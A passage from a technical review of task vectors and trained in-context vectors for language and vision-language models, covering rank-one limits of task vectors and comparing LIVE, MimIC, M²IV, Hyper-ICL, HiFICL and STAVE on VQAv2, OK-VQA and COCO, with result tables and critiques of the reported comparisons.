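They studied small transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax. Each prompt has its own random matrix $W$ and demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = W x_i$, and the model must work out $Wx$ for a new $x$. An empty token between $x_i$ and $y_i$ plays the part of the arrow in prompts such as "France → Paris". Dong and colleagues analyzed the solutions at which training can settle. In these, the first layer fills each arrow token with a weighted sum of the demonstrations:

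$$\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

The weights that the small transformers learned closely matched this prediction.

With $n$ demonstrations, one attention layer of this kind estimates $W$ as a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, a matrix whose rank can be as high as $n$. With only a task vector, the estimate is

$$W' = \bar y\, \bar x^\top, \qquad W'x = (\bar x \cdot x)\, \bar y$$

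This matrix has rank one, so every prediction lies along $\bar y$, and the query determines only its size and sign. MimIC has the same restriction within a single head. In the small transformers, a task vector performed about as well as one demonstration.

To test the idea on a real language model, Dong and colleagues looked for tasks that a rank-one matrix cannot solve. They combined a task with its inverse, so that the model must turn "a" into "A" but "B" into "b". A matrix $W$ would then have to satisfy both $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. If $W$ has rank one, all its outputs lie on one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ again gives $x = c^2 x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1, and $W$ can only copy the input or negate it.

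They ran the test on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the tasks:

| | One way, demonstrations | One way, task vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 100 | 91 | 100 | 55 |
| English and French | 83 | 84 | 54 | 35 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 99 | 95 | 80 | 41 |
| Singular and plural | 88 | 78 | 76 | 51 |

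On the letter task, the model with the task vector could find the right letter but not the right case. The two exceptions, both of which the theory allows, were copying letters and producing antonyms. Dong and colleagues treat antonyms as a form of negation. The task vector scored 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% for demonstrations.

The letter task is the clearest evidence, because demonstrations solve it perfectly in both directions. On translation and grammar, demonstrations also do much worse when the task runs in both directions, so the difficulty of those tasks explains part of the task vector's loss.

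The rank limit doesn't apply literally to a real model, though. A model whose outputs all lay on one line could not turn 26 lowercase letters into 26 different capitals, but Llama-7B does that 91% of the time with a task vector. The later layers must supply most of the mapping, using what the model already knows. The results also fit Todd and colleagues' simpler account, in which a vector only selects an operation the model already knows, such as "give the opposite". "Translate into whichever language this word is not in" may not be one of those operations.

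Other evidence from Llama supports the blending idea more directly. When Dong and colleagues altered the demonstrations one at a time, later ones affected the task vector more than earlier ones, in line with their theory. They originally called the idea the "Linear Combination Conjecture". In the version presented at ICLR 2026, they refer to "representative demonstrations" instead, which is a weaker claim about how the blending works.

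Their remedy is to keep a few demonstrations in the prompt and insert a different task vector at every arrow. On Llama-13B with one demonstration in the prompt, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 44.8% without a vector, 60.4% with a vector at the last arrow and 61.8% with a vector at each arrow. With four demonstrations, the scores were 67.2%, 70.4% and 72.5%. The extra vectors add only one or two points, and the prompt still contains some of the demonstrations that the vectors were meant to replace. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) also found signs that information about a task is spread over several vectors.

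In visual question answering, as in the two-way tasks, the model has to infer from each query which kind of answer to give. Answering "yes" to a counting question might therefore be the same kind of mistake as giving the right letter in the wrong case. This parallel is untested, and it would apply only to task vectors, which act on one token at one layer. The rank argument does not apply to LIVE, whose vectors are also fixed, because LIVE adds a vector to every token at every layer.

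## Training vectors to imitate the demonstrations

One can also train a vector to have the same effect as demonstrations, rather than extract it from the model's activations. Training runs the model twice on each question, once with demonstrations in the prompt and once with only the question and the vector. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector until the second run resembles the first. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher. Here the teacher and the student are the same frozen model, and only the vector changes.

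Any one set of demonstrations has quirks. For example, the model tends to repeat the answer from the last example. Training therefore uses many random sets, so that the vector captures what they have in common.

### How LIVE works

Peng and colleagues applied this idea to visual question answering with LIVE, whose vector $v_\ell$ and weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ change every token's hidden state:

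$$h^{(\ell)}_t \leftarrow h^{(\ell)}_t + \alpha_\ell v_\ell$$

The vectors start as small random numbers. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Take a question from a set of 8,000 training pairs, and draw 32 other pairs at random as demonstrations.
2. Run the model with the demonstrations and record its next-token probabilities, $P_D$.
3. Run the model on the question alone, with the vectors added, to get $P_v$.
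4. Adjust the vectors and weights to lower the loss

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(P_D \,\|\, P_v) + \lambda L_{\text{answer}}, \qquad L_{\text{answer}} = -\sum_t \log P_v(y_t)$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's and grows as they diverge. The second term is low when the student gives the correct answer $y$ a high probability. Peng and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and went through the training pairs ten times.

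The two terms carry different information. Suppose the teacher gives "8" a probability of 0.6 and "eight" 0.3 for the question about the stop sign. The KL term rewards the student for reproducing both probabilities, while the answer term depends only on the probability the student gives to the answer in the dataset.

Using random sets of demonstrations also changes what the student should aim for. For a given question, let $\bar P$ be the teacher's average prediction over all the sets it might receive. Then

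$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_D \,\|\, P_v)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, P_v) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_D \,\|\, \bar P)\big]$$

The last term does not depend on the vector, so the ideal student matches the average prediction. Averaging predictions usually makes them more accurate, because errors from particular demonstrations partly cancel. A student could therefore outperform its teacher through imitation alone, if the vector is flexible enough to match the average.

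### LIVE's results

On Idefics-9b, LIVE scored 58.54% on VQAv2, compared with 56.18% for 32 demonstrations in the prompt. On OK-VQA it scored 50.08%, compared with 48.48%. It also nearly eliminated the errors seen with training-free vectors, with 3 yes/no hallucinations and 2 meaningless answers in 10,000 replies. In captioning, it scored 117.38 CIDEr, 11 points more than with 32 demonstrations. On Idefics2, it outscored its eight-shot teacher by 4.1 points on VQAv2 and 0.8 on OK-VQA.

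The comparison with 32 random demonstrations is uneven, because LIVE learned from 8,000 labelled pairs. Someone with that many pairs could also search them for demonstrations that resemble each query. Against 32 demonstrations retrieved by image similarity, LIVE leads by only half a point on VQAv2, which could be chance, and trails by a point on OK-VQA. Its clear advantage over retrieved demonstrations is therefore speed.

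LIVE needs a fair amount of training data. With 100 training pairs, it did no better than zero-shot. Its VQAv2 score rose to 49.66% with 300 pairs, 53.71% with 1,000 and 56.64% with 2,000, the first size at which it beat the 32-shot prompt. On OK-VQA, it fell just short of the 32-shot prompt with 4,000 pairs and beat it with 6,000.

A separate vector for each layer also matters. With a single trained vector shared by all layers, the model scored only 37.94% on VQAv2 and 41.07% on OK-VQA. The VQAv2 score is lower than the training-free task vector's.

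Peng and colleagues report that LIVE easily beats LoRA, which scored 49.02% on VQAv2, but they had attached LoRA only to the model's final output layer. When they applied it to every layer's attention output, it scored 57.57%, within a point of LIVE. That version trained 80 times as many values, though, and still trailed LIVE by five points on OK-VQA.

### What the teacher contributes

Peng and colleagues trained LIVE with each part of the loss alone to separate the effects of imitation and correct answers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

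| | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (32-shot) | 56.18 | 48.48 |
| LIVE, imitation only | 54.76 | 46.94 |
| LIVE, answers only | 41.64 | 43.96 |
| LIVE, both | 58.54 | 50.08 |

Imitation alone closed 95% of the gap between zero-shot and 32-shot accuracy on VQAv2 and 91% on OK-VQA. LIVE needs the answer loss to outperform the demonstrations.

The low score from training on answers alone is harder to interpret. That vector had the same form as the others, so it could in principle have taken the values that scored 58.54%, and the training must be what held it back. A single correct answer per question may give too little information. Peng and colleagues may also have chosen the learning rates and other settings for the combined loss, and these may have worked poorly for the answer loss.

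The teacher does not need many demonstrations. Peng and colleagues varied the number it saw and compared LIVE with a prompt that contained the same number:

| Demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, prompt | 51.39 | 53.72 | 54.24 | 55.70 | 56.18 |
| VQAv2, LIVE | 56.84 | 57.60 | 58.25 | 58.27 | 58.54 |
| OK-VQA, prompt | 40.75 | 46.11 | 46.79 | 47.70 | 48.48 |
| OK-VQA, LIVE | 47.51 | 47.68 | 49.40 | 49.71 | 50.08 |

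A vector trained with only one demonstration per question in the teacher's prompt still beat the 32-shot prompt on VQAv2. Because training covers thousands of questions, the vector is still trained on thousands of different demonstrations. These runs also used the answer loss, so the result cannot be attributed entirely to averaging over demonstrations.

On VQAv2, demonstrations retrieved by image similarity make a better prompt than random ones, but they were worse for training LIVE. It scored 57.68% when trained on retrieved demonstrations, 0.9 points less than with random ones. Peng and colleagues suspect that retrieved demonstrations contain too much information specific to one question, which makes it harder to learn what is common across questions.

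### MimIC: a vector for each head

Jiang and colleagues kept the teacher but changed both the vector and the measure of imitation. With MimIC's trained vector $v$ and its query-dependent size, a head's output becomes

$$\mathrm{SA}(q, K, V) + \tilde\mu\, v, \qquad \tilde\mu = \frac{e^{f(q)}}{e^{f(q)} + Z_2}$$

Here $Z_2$ is the same sum as in the attention identity, and the trained linear function $f$ replaces $\log Z_1$, which the model cannot compute without demonstrations. MimIC has about 260,000 trained parameters, twice as many as LIVE.

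LIVE's student copies only the teacher's output probabilities. MimIC's student copies its hidden states at every layer:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \big\lVert h^{(\ell)}_t - h'^{(\ell)}_t \big\rVert_2^2$$

In this formula, $h$ is the student's state for token $t$ of the query, $h'$ is the teacher's, and $N$ is the number of layers. The loss also includes an answer term with a weight of 0.5. Each training question now provides a target of 4,096 numbers for every token at every layer, which may be why MimIC learns from less data.

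Jiang and colleagues gave each method 1,000 training examples. The teacher's prompts contained 32 demonstrations for Idefics-9b and eight for Idefics2, as did the prompts in the first row. VQAv2 and OK-VQA scores are percentages, and COCO scores are CIDEr.

| | Idefics-9b, VQAv2 | Idefics-9b, OK-VQA | Idefics-9b, COCO | Idefics2, VQAv2 | Idefics2, OK-VQA | Idefics2, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
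| Prompt | 56.18 | 48.48 | 105.89 | 66.20 | 57.68 | 122.51 |
| LIVE | 53.71 | 46.05 | 112.76 | 67.60 | 54.86 | 126.04 |
| LoRA | 55.60 | 47.06 | 97.75 | 66.54 | 55.05 | 116.69 |
| MimIC | 59.64 | 52.05 | 114.89 | 69.29 | 58.74 | 132.87 |

MimIC was the only method that beat the prompt in all six comparisons. With little training data, LIVE's accuracy on VQAv2 with Idefics-9b fell to 53.71%, below that of the demonstrations it was trained to imitate. On the same model, MimIC beat the 32-shot prompt after training on only 200 examples.

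This advantage shrinks with more data. When Jiang and colleagues trained MimIC on 8,000 examples, its lead over LIVE on Idefics-9b fell from 5.9 to 1.7 points on VQAv2, and from 6.0 to 3.8 on OK-VQA. They also report each trained method's score from its best epoch, which makes the scores slightly too high if they chose that epoch using the test questions.

MimIC's captions named absent objects less often than its teacher's did. On Idefics-9b, 8.51% of MimIC's captions named one, about half the share with 32 demonstrations in the prompt, even though they mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present. Training MimIC with a four-shot teacher lowered the share to 5.39%, just below the zero-shot figure. MimIC may make fewer of these errors because a vector learned from many random sets of demonstrations cannot copy an object from any one demonstration's photograph.

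On two multiple-choice benchmarks, SEED-Bench and MMMU-Pro, MimIC trailed a prompt with two demonstrations on Idefics2 by about one point.

### How much the fixed form costs

Jiang and colleagues also tested several versions of MimIC on Idefics-9b:

| | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size for all heads | 57.89 | 50.86 | 111.98 |
| Same size for all queries | 57.95 | 50.94 | 112.48 |
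| Query's own contribution scaled by $1-\mu$ | 58.84 | 51.13 | 113.07 |
| Direction computed from the query | 47.68 | 42.61 | 112.88 |
| Full MimIC | 59.64 | 52.05 | 114.89 |

In the version with the same size for all queries, the additions in each layer sum to one fixed vector, so it has the same form as LIVE except that it acts directly after attention. It still beat the 32-shot prompt on all three benchmarks, and on VQAv2 it scored 4.2 points higher than LIVE with the same 1,000 examples. Letting the size vary with the query added only another 1.7 points. Where the vector was added and how it was trained therefore made more difference than whether it was fixed.

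PCA-ICV is a more direct comparison because its vectors have the same form as LIVE's, and almost the only difference is their values. LIVE scored 24 points higher on VQAv2 and 19 higher on OK-VQA. When trained without the answer loss, it was still 20 and 16 points ahead. Training a fixed vector removes most of the failure on these benchmarks, so poor extraction explains much more of the failure than the fixed form does.

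The difference in the amount of data complicates this conclusion. PCA-ICV used 32 demonstrations, while LIVE used 8,000 pairs and gained nothing from the first 100. PCA-ICV might also improve with thousands of examples, although its basic method would stay the same.

The most flexible version in the table performs worst. It computes the whole direction of the added vector from $q$, which requires a matrix in every head and about 17 million trained values. Jiang and colleagues think it fit noise in the demonstrations it was trained on. With only 1,000 examples, a fixed direction may help because it can fit less of that noise. More data might reverse the result, but they did not test that.

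The version that scales down the query's own contribution follows the attention identity more exactly than MimIC but scored 0.8 points lower on VQAv2, so a closer match to the formula does not guarantee a better result.

### M²IV: vectors for attention and the MLP

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *M²IV*, gave each layer two vectors, one for the output of attention and one for the output of the MLP:

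$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \big(a_\ell + \alpha^a_\ell v^a_\ell\big) + \big(m_\ell + \alpha^m_\ell v^m_\ell\big)$$

Here $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the two outputs. The argument for the second vector is that demonstrations change the MLP's output by a separate additive term, as they do in attention. But the proof treats the MLP as a single matrix, and real MLPs are not linear, so support for this design has to come from experiments.

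The training data also differ from LIVE's. Li and colleagues clustered each dataset by image and question, and used the most central example of each cluster as a training question. This gave 2,000 questions for VQAv2. They paired each question with 16 random demonstrations in two different orders.

The loss has three parts. Two are an imitation term and an answer term much like LIVE's. The third, called the synergistic loss, compares the outputs of attention and the MLP. Let $M_{ij}$ be the correlation between component $i$ of one and component $j$ of the other. The loss at each layer is

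$$\sum_i (1 - M_{ii})^2 + \gamma \sum_{i \ne j} M_{ij}^2$$

It pushes matching components to agree and different components to be unrelated.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the models OpenFlamingo v2, Idefics2 and LLaVA-NeXT. GQA and A-OKVQA require several steps of reasoning, CVQA has questions about images from different cultures, and VL-ICL Bench tests in-context learning itself. The last three columns are for M²IV with one part of the loss removed.

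| | 16-shot | LIVE | M²IV | No answers | No imitation | No synergistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 60.08 | 62.22 | 63.93 | 61.53 | 56.87 | 53.13 |
| VizWiz | 39.88 | 39.17 | 43.40 | 39.64 | 32.42 | 28.61 |
| OK-VQA | 51.37 | 53.47 | 55.37 | 53.90 | 45.79 | 47.30 |
| GQA | 69.70 | 69.20 | 73.81 | 72.02 | 64.95 | 58.92 |
| A-OKVQA | 50.92 | 51.60 | 53.59 | 50.79 | 43.91 | 38.79 |
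| CVQA | 56.39 | 55.42 | 60.11 | 59.83 | 51.33 | 43.17 |
| VL-ICL Bench | 29.08 | 29.95 | 33.36 | 30.81 | 24.39 | 22.63 |

M²IV beat the 16-shot prompt by 3.7 points on average, while LIVE beat it by only 0.5. The results varied by model, however, and on LLaVA-NeXT, LIVE outscored M²IV on VQAv2, OK-VQA and A-OKVQA. Li and colleagues count M²IV as the best method in 18 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark, but by their individual scores it is best in 17.

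Training M²IV without the answer loss lowered its scores by only about two points on average, and it still beat the 16-shot prompt on five of the seven benchmarks. Removing the imitation loss lowered scores by nine points, and removing the synergistic loss lowered them by 13. Li and colleagues conclude that the synergistic loss is the basis of the method.

Without the synergistic loss, M²IV scored nine points lower than LIVE on VQAv2, which is odd because it is then essentially LIVE with a second set of vectors and different training questions. The different questions explain little of the gap, because LIVE still scored 59.81% when Li and colleagues trained it on M²IV's data. The extra vectors should not do so much harm either, since training could leave them close to zero. Two sets of vectors may be hard to train together without the synergistic loss, or the other settings may suit only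 the full loss. In either case, the 13-point difference does not measure how much the synergistic loss would add to another method.

Li and colleagues also extended the training to more demonstrations than a prompt can hold by processing them in overlapping groups and combining the MLP outputs. With 256 demonstrations, M²IV reached 65.92% on VQAv2, two points more than with 16. When the models were instead given 256 demonstrations over several turns of conversation, they scored only 59.73%, slightly less than with a 16-shot prompt.

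### Hyper-ICL: changing attention scores

LIVE, MimIC and M²IV all add something to the model's activations. Alipour Talemi, Kashiani and Afghah (2026), in *Hyper-ICL*, published in June 2026, instead changed how strongly tokens attend to each other. Before the softmax, their method adds a trained term to the score between tokens $i$ and $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + g_i\, \frac{(q_i U_q)\cdot(k_j U_k)}{\sqrt{r}}$$

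The trained matrices $U_q$ and $U_k$ shrink the query and key vectors from length $d$ to length $r$, which is 4 in the main experiments. The gate $g_i$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $q_i$, sets the strength of the change for each token. The head still outputs a weighted average of the query's own value vectors, so the method adds no stored content. The method is closer to a gated LoRA adapter than to a steering vector.

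Alipour Talemi and colleagues argue that demonstrations mainly affect where the model attends. The attention identity supports this only indirectly, because adding keys does not by itself change the ratios of attention among the query's own tokens. Hyper-ICL therefore leaves out the direct effect of demonstrations and models an effect that arises only in later layers.

Hyper-ICL nevertheless outperformed MimIC. With 1,000 training examples on Idefics-9b, it scored 62.08% on VQAv2, 55.31% on OK-VQA and 117.44 CIDEr on COCO, beating MimIC by 2.4, 3.3 and 2.6 points. On Idefics2, it led by 1.9, 3.5 and 2.8 points. The scores for older methods on these two models match those of Jiang and colleagues to the second decimal, so they appear to come from that paper. Hyper-ICL also beat MimIC on LLaVA-Interleave and LLaVA-OneVision, by 1 to 2 points on VQAv2 and 4 to 6 on OK-VQA. It has 4.5 times as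 many trained values as MimIC but is almost as fast as zero-shot prompting, taking 59 milliseconds per query compared with 57.

Like MimIC, Hyper-ICL learns from the teacher's hidden states at every layer. It measures their distance from the student's in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that can represent tree-like relationships with little distortion. Alipour Talemi and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on Idefics-9b:

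| | VQAv2 | OK-VQA |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (32-shot) | 56.18 | 48.48 |
| Answers only | 57.11 | 49.23 |
| Imitation only | 60.53 | 53.78 |
| Both, ordinary distance | 59.64 | 53.76 |
| Both, hyperbolic distance | 62.08 | 55.31 |

Hyper-ICL's module beat the teacher by 4.4 points on VQAv2 and 5.3 on OK-VQA when trained only to imitate it, whereas LIVE's imitation-only vector fell slightly short of the teacher. Hyper-ICL's result would be expected if a student can learn the teacher's average behavior over many sets of demonstrations. Its module may come closer to that average because it is more flexible than LIVE's vectors and its targets are more detailed. Hyper-ICL also beat the 32-shot prompt when trained on answers alone, so LIVE's poor result without a teacher does not hold for every method.

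To test their choice to modify attention scores, Alipour Talemi and colleagues applied the same kind of module to the attention output instead. Accuracy fell to 58.42% on VQAv2 and 50.18% on OK-VQA. MimIC also changes the attention output but scores higher than this version on both benchmarks, so it is the fairer comparison. The attention-score method beats MimIC by a smaller margin of two to three points, and some of that may come from the hyperbolic loss, which MimIC does not use.

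The gate's value correlated moderately with how much real demonstrations changed a token's attention (0.41 on VQAv2 and 0.56 on OK-VQA).

### How closely the student copies the teacher

These methods can beat demonstrations without closely reproducing their effect. Jiang and colleagues measured the distance between each method's hidden states and those of the 32-shot model at the first answer token, averaged over layers. On VQAv2, the distance was 42.97 for the zero-shot model, 33.79 for LIVE and 30.17 for MimIC, so MimIC removed only 30% of the zero-shot distance. Some of the rest is unavoidable because the 32-shot model's own hidden states vary with the random choice of demonstrations, but Jiang and colleagues do not report by how much.

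The LoRA results show that a model can be accurate without hidden states similar to those of the 32-shot model. LoRA was trained on answers alone, and its hidden states ended up at a distance of 61.18 from the 32-shot model's, farther away than the zero-shot model's. It still scored 55.60% on VQAv2, less than a percentage point below the score with demonstrations.

With more data, LoRA overtook MimIC on Idefics2. When both were trained on 8,000 examples, LoRA scored 75.24% on VQAv2 and 64.26% on OK-VQA, compared with 72.85% and 61.76% for MimIC. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a limit that imitation places on MimIC's performance. That limit cannot be the teacher's accuracy, since MimIC beat its eight-shot teacher by almost seven points on VQAv2. LoRA also trained 68 times as many values, which could explain its lead just as well.

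In the ablations of LIVE, M²IV and Hyper-ICL, removing the teacher lowered VQAv2 scores by 5 to 17 points. But all three methods were designed around a teacher and probably tuned with one, so a fair test would tune the version without a teacher separately.

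## Training vectors on correct answers instead

A vector trained to imitate the effect of demonstrations can also reproduce their harmful effects, and some models answer less accurately with demonstrations than without. Li and colleagues found that eight demonstrations lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.6 from 70% to 68% on VQAv2 and from 63% to 56% on OK-VQA. LIVE and MimIC already use the correct answers in part of their loss, so one could remove the part that imitates demonstrations and train the vectors on the answers alone.

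This also makes training much cheaper, because the model no longer has to process a long prompt full of images at every step. On VQAv2 with Idefics2, MimIC took 7.5 times as long to train as HiFICL, the teacher-free method that Li and colleagues published in March 2026, and needed 14.3 times as much computation. (They are not the Li and colleagues who developed M²IV.)

### HiFICL: trained keys and values

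HiFICL's eight artificial key-value pairs per head act like eight extra tokens in the prompt. The keys and the values are each the product of two smaller matrices:

$$K_D = K_A K_B, \qquad V_D = V_A V_B$$

$K_A$ and $V_A$ are $8 \times r$ matrices. $K_B$ and $V_B$ are $r \times 128$, with one column for each component of a key or value. The rank $r$ is usually 8. Gradient descent trains all four matrices to minimize the answer loss, $-\sum_t \log P(y_t)$, while the model stays frozen.

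Training starts with $V_B$ at zero, so the artificial values add nothing at first. Li and colleagues write that this gives a smooth start from the base model, but the match is not exact because the artificial keys still receive attention, which scales down the head's output from the query by the factor $1-\mu$. If a head attended equally to a 128-token prompt and the eight artificial tokens, its output would shrink by about 6% before the first training step.

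They also describe the factorization as a way to save parameters and as a bottleneck that limits overfitting, but at rank 8 it is neither. The two factors contain 1,088 numbers, while the keys contain 1,024, and the product can equal any eight keys because a matrix with eight rows cannot have a rank above 8. The factorization restricts the keys only at rank 4, which they used for two of their six main results. Removing it still lowered accuracy, so it probably helps by changing the path that gradient descent takes.

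Their main comparison uses 1,000 training examples per task:

| | Idefics2, VQAv2 | Idefics2, OK-VQA | Idefics2, COCO | LLaVA-Interleave, VQAv2 | LLaVA-Interleave, OK-VQA | LLaVA-Interleave, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-shot | 66.20 | 57.68 | 121.19 | 68.19 | 43.84 | 120.85 |
| LoRA | 69.14 | 55.05 | 126.65 | 70.12 | 48.19 | 106.65 |
| LIVE | 67.60 | 54.86 | 127.64 | 74.17 | 51.77 | 127.43 |
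| MimIC | 69.29 | 58.74 | 128.27 | 74.40 | 52.29 | 131.69 |
| HiFICL | 72.08 | 59.56 | 129.51 | 74.66 | 54.19 | 133.15 |

HiFICL has the best score in every column, but two of the comparisons are weaker than they look. On Idefics2 captions, Jiang and colleagues had reported 132.87 for MimIC, which is higher than HiFICL's score. When Ding and colleagues reran both methods, MimIC again scored higher, at 132.42 against 128.69.

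LoRA's scores also depend heavily on its settings. Li and colleagues used rank 16, following earlier work, and attribute LoRA's low captioning score on LLaVA-Interleave to overfitting. In a second comparison, with both methods at rank 8, that score rose to 133.07, and LoRA beat HiFICL in four of the six columns, with about four times as many trained values.

On Idefics-9b, HiFICL and MimIC are practically tied (59.71% and 59.64% on VQAv2), which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's cross-attention design. On LLaVA-v1.6, where demonstrations hurt, HiFICL leads by 3.5 points on VQAv2 and 2.3 on OK-VQA. This fits the idea that MimIC does worse when it learns to imitate the effect of harmful demonstrations. But HiFICL's largest lead on OK-VQA, 3.7 points, came with LLaVA-OneVision, which eight demonstrations improve by 18 points.

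### What the HiFICL ablations show

Li and colleagues tested four changes to HiFICL on Idefics2:

| | VQAv2 | OK-VQA | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiFICL | 72.08 | 59.56 | 129.51 |
| Teacher added | 70.09 | 59.13 | 128.44 |
| Query's own contribution at full weight | 70.14 | 58.51 | 128.08 |
| Keys without factorization | 70.58 | 55.72 | 126.52 |
| Values without factorization | 69.31 | 56.86 | 126.18 |

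The version with a teacher also learns to match the hidden states that the model produces when given demonstrations, as in MimIC. This lowered the score by two points on VQAv2 but only 0.4 on OK-VQA. Ding and colleagues ran HiFICL three times on Idefics2, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 points on VQAv2 and 0.5 on OK-VQA. The drop on VQAv2 is therefore probably real, but the drop on OK-VQA could be chance.

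Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher sets a ceiling on performance. But HiFICL with a teacher still beat the 8-shot prompt by almost four points on VQAv2, so, as with MimIC, the ceiling is not the teacher's own accuracy. The teacher may still limit performance in a milder way, because matching thousands of hidden-state values uses up flexibility that the keys and values need to get answers right.

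Removing the factor $1-\mu$, so that the query's own contribution gets its full weight, lowered the VQAv2 score by 1.9 points. In MimIC, including the same factor slightly lowered accuracy, so whether it helps seems to depend on the rest of the method.

### STAVE: two vectors at the input

In October 2026, Ding and colleagues cut the number of trained values much further with STAVE (Structured Task Adaptation via Embeddings), which adds two trained vectors to the model's input. It adds the readout vector to the tokens that produce the answer, which are the final prompt token and any others in the phrase that introduces the answer, such as "Answer:". It adds the context vector to the tokens of the image, the question and any instruction. Both vectors are added only once, before the first layer.

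If vector $v_r$ covers $N_r$ tokens of a prompt, each of those tokens' embeddings $e_t$ changes by

$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \frac{v_r}{\sqrt{N_r}}$$

If there are two readout tokens, each receives about 71% of their vector, and if there are 100 context tokens, each receives a tenth of theirs. Within each group, the squared norms of the changes add up to $\lVert v_r \rVert^2$ regardless of the number of tokens, so the total change is not much larger for a model that uses 729 tokens per image than for one that uses 64.

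This rule matters more than any other design choice Ding and colleagues tested on VQAv2. Without it, accuracy fell from 73.46% to 67.61% on Idefics2 and from 76.12% to 74.96% on LLaVA-Interleave. The rule barely changes what the vectors can do, because every image takes up the same number of tokens in a given model, so an unscaled vector could learn almost the same additions by being smaller. But it does change how far each training step moves the context tokens relative to the readout tokens. Ding and colleagues kept the learning rate the same when they removed the rule, so most of the six-point loss on Idefics2 probably comes from badly sized steps.

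They argue for changing the input mainly because a vector added halfway up the model cannot influence the layers below it, while a change to the input passes through every layer and can alter how each one distributes its attention. Changing the input also removes the need to search for a layer or a set of heads, and the number of trained values does not grow with the model's depth.

STAVE runs at zero-shot speed. After the first token, it takes 23.9 milliseconds per token on Idefics2, compared with 27.4 for LIVE, 31.6 for MimIC and 34.3 for HiFICL. Part of this difference may come from the wrapper code in which the three slower methods ran. Peng and colleagues had measured almost no slowdown for LIVE on Idefics-9b (56.8 milliseconds per forward pass, compared with 56.7 without it).

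### Why one shared vector is diluted

Ding and colleagues justify the second vector with a calculation about the start of training. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input embedding of token $t$. It shows how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to that token would affect the loss. If a vector of length $\rho$ covers a set of tokens $S$ under the scaling rule, the most it can lower the loss, to a first approximation, is

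$$\Gamma(S) = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{|S|}}\, \Big\lVert \sum_{t \in S} g_t \Big\rVert$$

Tokens with zero gradient increase $|S|$ without adding to the sum. If only two tokens out of 100 had a nonzero gradient, a vector shared by all 100 would achieve $\sqrt{2/100}$, or 14%, of what it could achieve if applied to those two alone.

On a flower-recognition task with Idefics2, image tokens would receive 61% of a shared update (measured by squared length) but account for 0.002% of the gradient. The readout tokens would receive 1.9% of the update and account for 76% of the gradient. The predicted fall in the loss per unit of vector length was 12.5 for one vector shared by all tokens and 27.1 for a vector added only to the readout tokens.

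The two groups also need different directions. The best directions for the readout tokens and the context tokens had a cosine of 0.03, so they were almost perpendicular, and a single vector cannot follow both. Two vectors with the same total length, on readout tokens $A$ and context tokens $B$, can achieve

$$\sqrt{\Gamma(A)^2 + \Gamma(B)^2} \;\ge\; \Gamma(A \cup B)$$

Ding and colleagues increased the image size in Qwen2.5-VL from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The shared vector lost 81% of its predicted effect on OK-VQA, while the pair of vectors kept its effect. Randomly dividing the tokens between two vectors worked barely better than using one, so the gain depends on which tokens share a vector.

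All this describes the first small steps. Differences after full training were much smaller:

| Vectors | Idefics2, VQAv2 | LLaVA-Interleave, VQAv2 | Idefics2, COCO | LLaVA-Interleave, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, on all tokens | 72.75 | 75.74 | 131.95 | 129.18 |
| One, on context tokens | 72.84 | 75.51 | 132.65 | 129.57 |
| One, on readout tokens | 71.78 | 75.86 | 132.24 | 129.85 |
| Two, text and image | 72.67 | 75.98 | 133.35 | 129.12 |
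| Two, readout and context (STAVE) | 73.46 | 76.12 | 134.38 | 131.78 |
| Seven, one per type of token | 72.72 | 75.84 | 133.91 | 130.19 |

On VQAv2, the single shared vector scores only 0.4 to 0.7 points below STAVE. With 4,096 trained values, it also scores slightly higher than MimIC and HiFICL did in the same team's reruns. Most of STAVE's success on visual questions therefore does not depend on the split.

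The split matters far more on the 18 text tasks. STAVE's lead over a shared vector averaged 27.5 points in the third of cases where the gradients of the two token groups agreed most, and 43.7 points in the third where they agreed least. Text prompts have no image tokens to dilute the vector, so the conflict between directions is the more likely cause of STAVE's lead on these tasks.

### Training with and without demonstrations

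STAVE has no teacher, but demonstrations still play a part in its training. Each training question appears in two prompts, one with between one and eight demonstrations and one with none. The loss is the sum of the two answer losses:

$$L = L_{\text{with}} + L_{\text{without}}$$

Writing $g_{\text{with}}$ and $g_{\text{without}}$ for the gradients of the two parts, a small enough step on the sum lowers the loss without demonstrations whenever

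$$g_{\text{without}} \cdot (g_{\text{without}} + g_{\text{with}}) > 0$$

This holds if the two gradients broadly agree. If they conflict strongly enough, practice with demonstrations makes the model worse without them.

Training the vectors on correct answers helped slightly in the experiments. The first four rows of the table show VQAv2 accuracy and CIDEr scores, and the last row shows average accuracy on text tasks in three language models. None of the test prompts contain demonstrations.

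| Training prompts | Both kinds | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2, VQAv2 | 73.46 | 73.32 | 72.41 |
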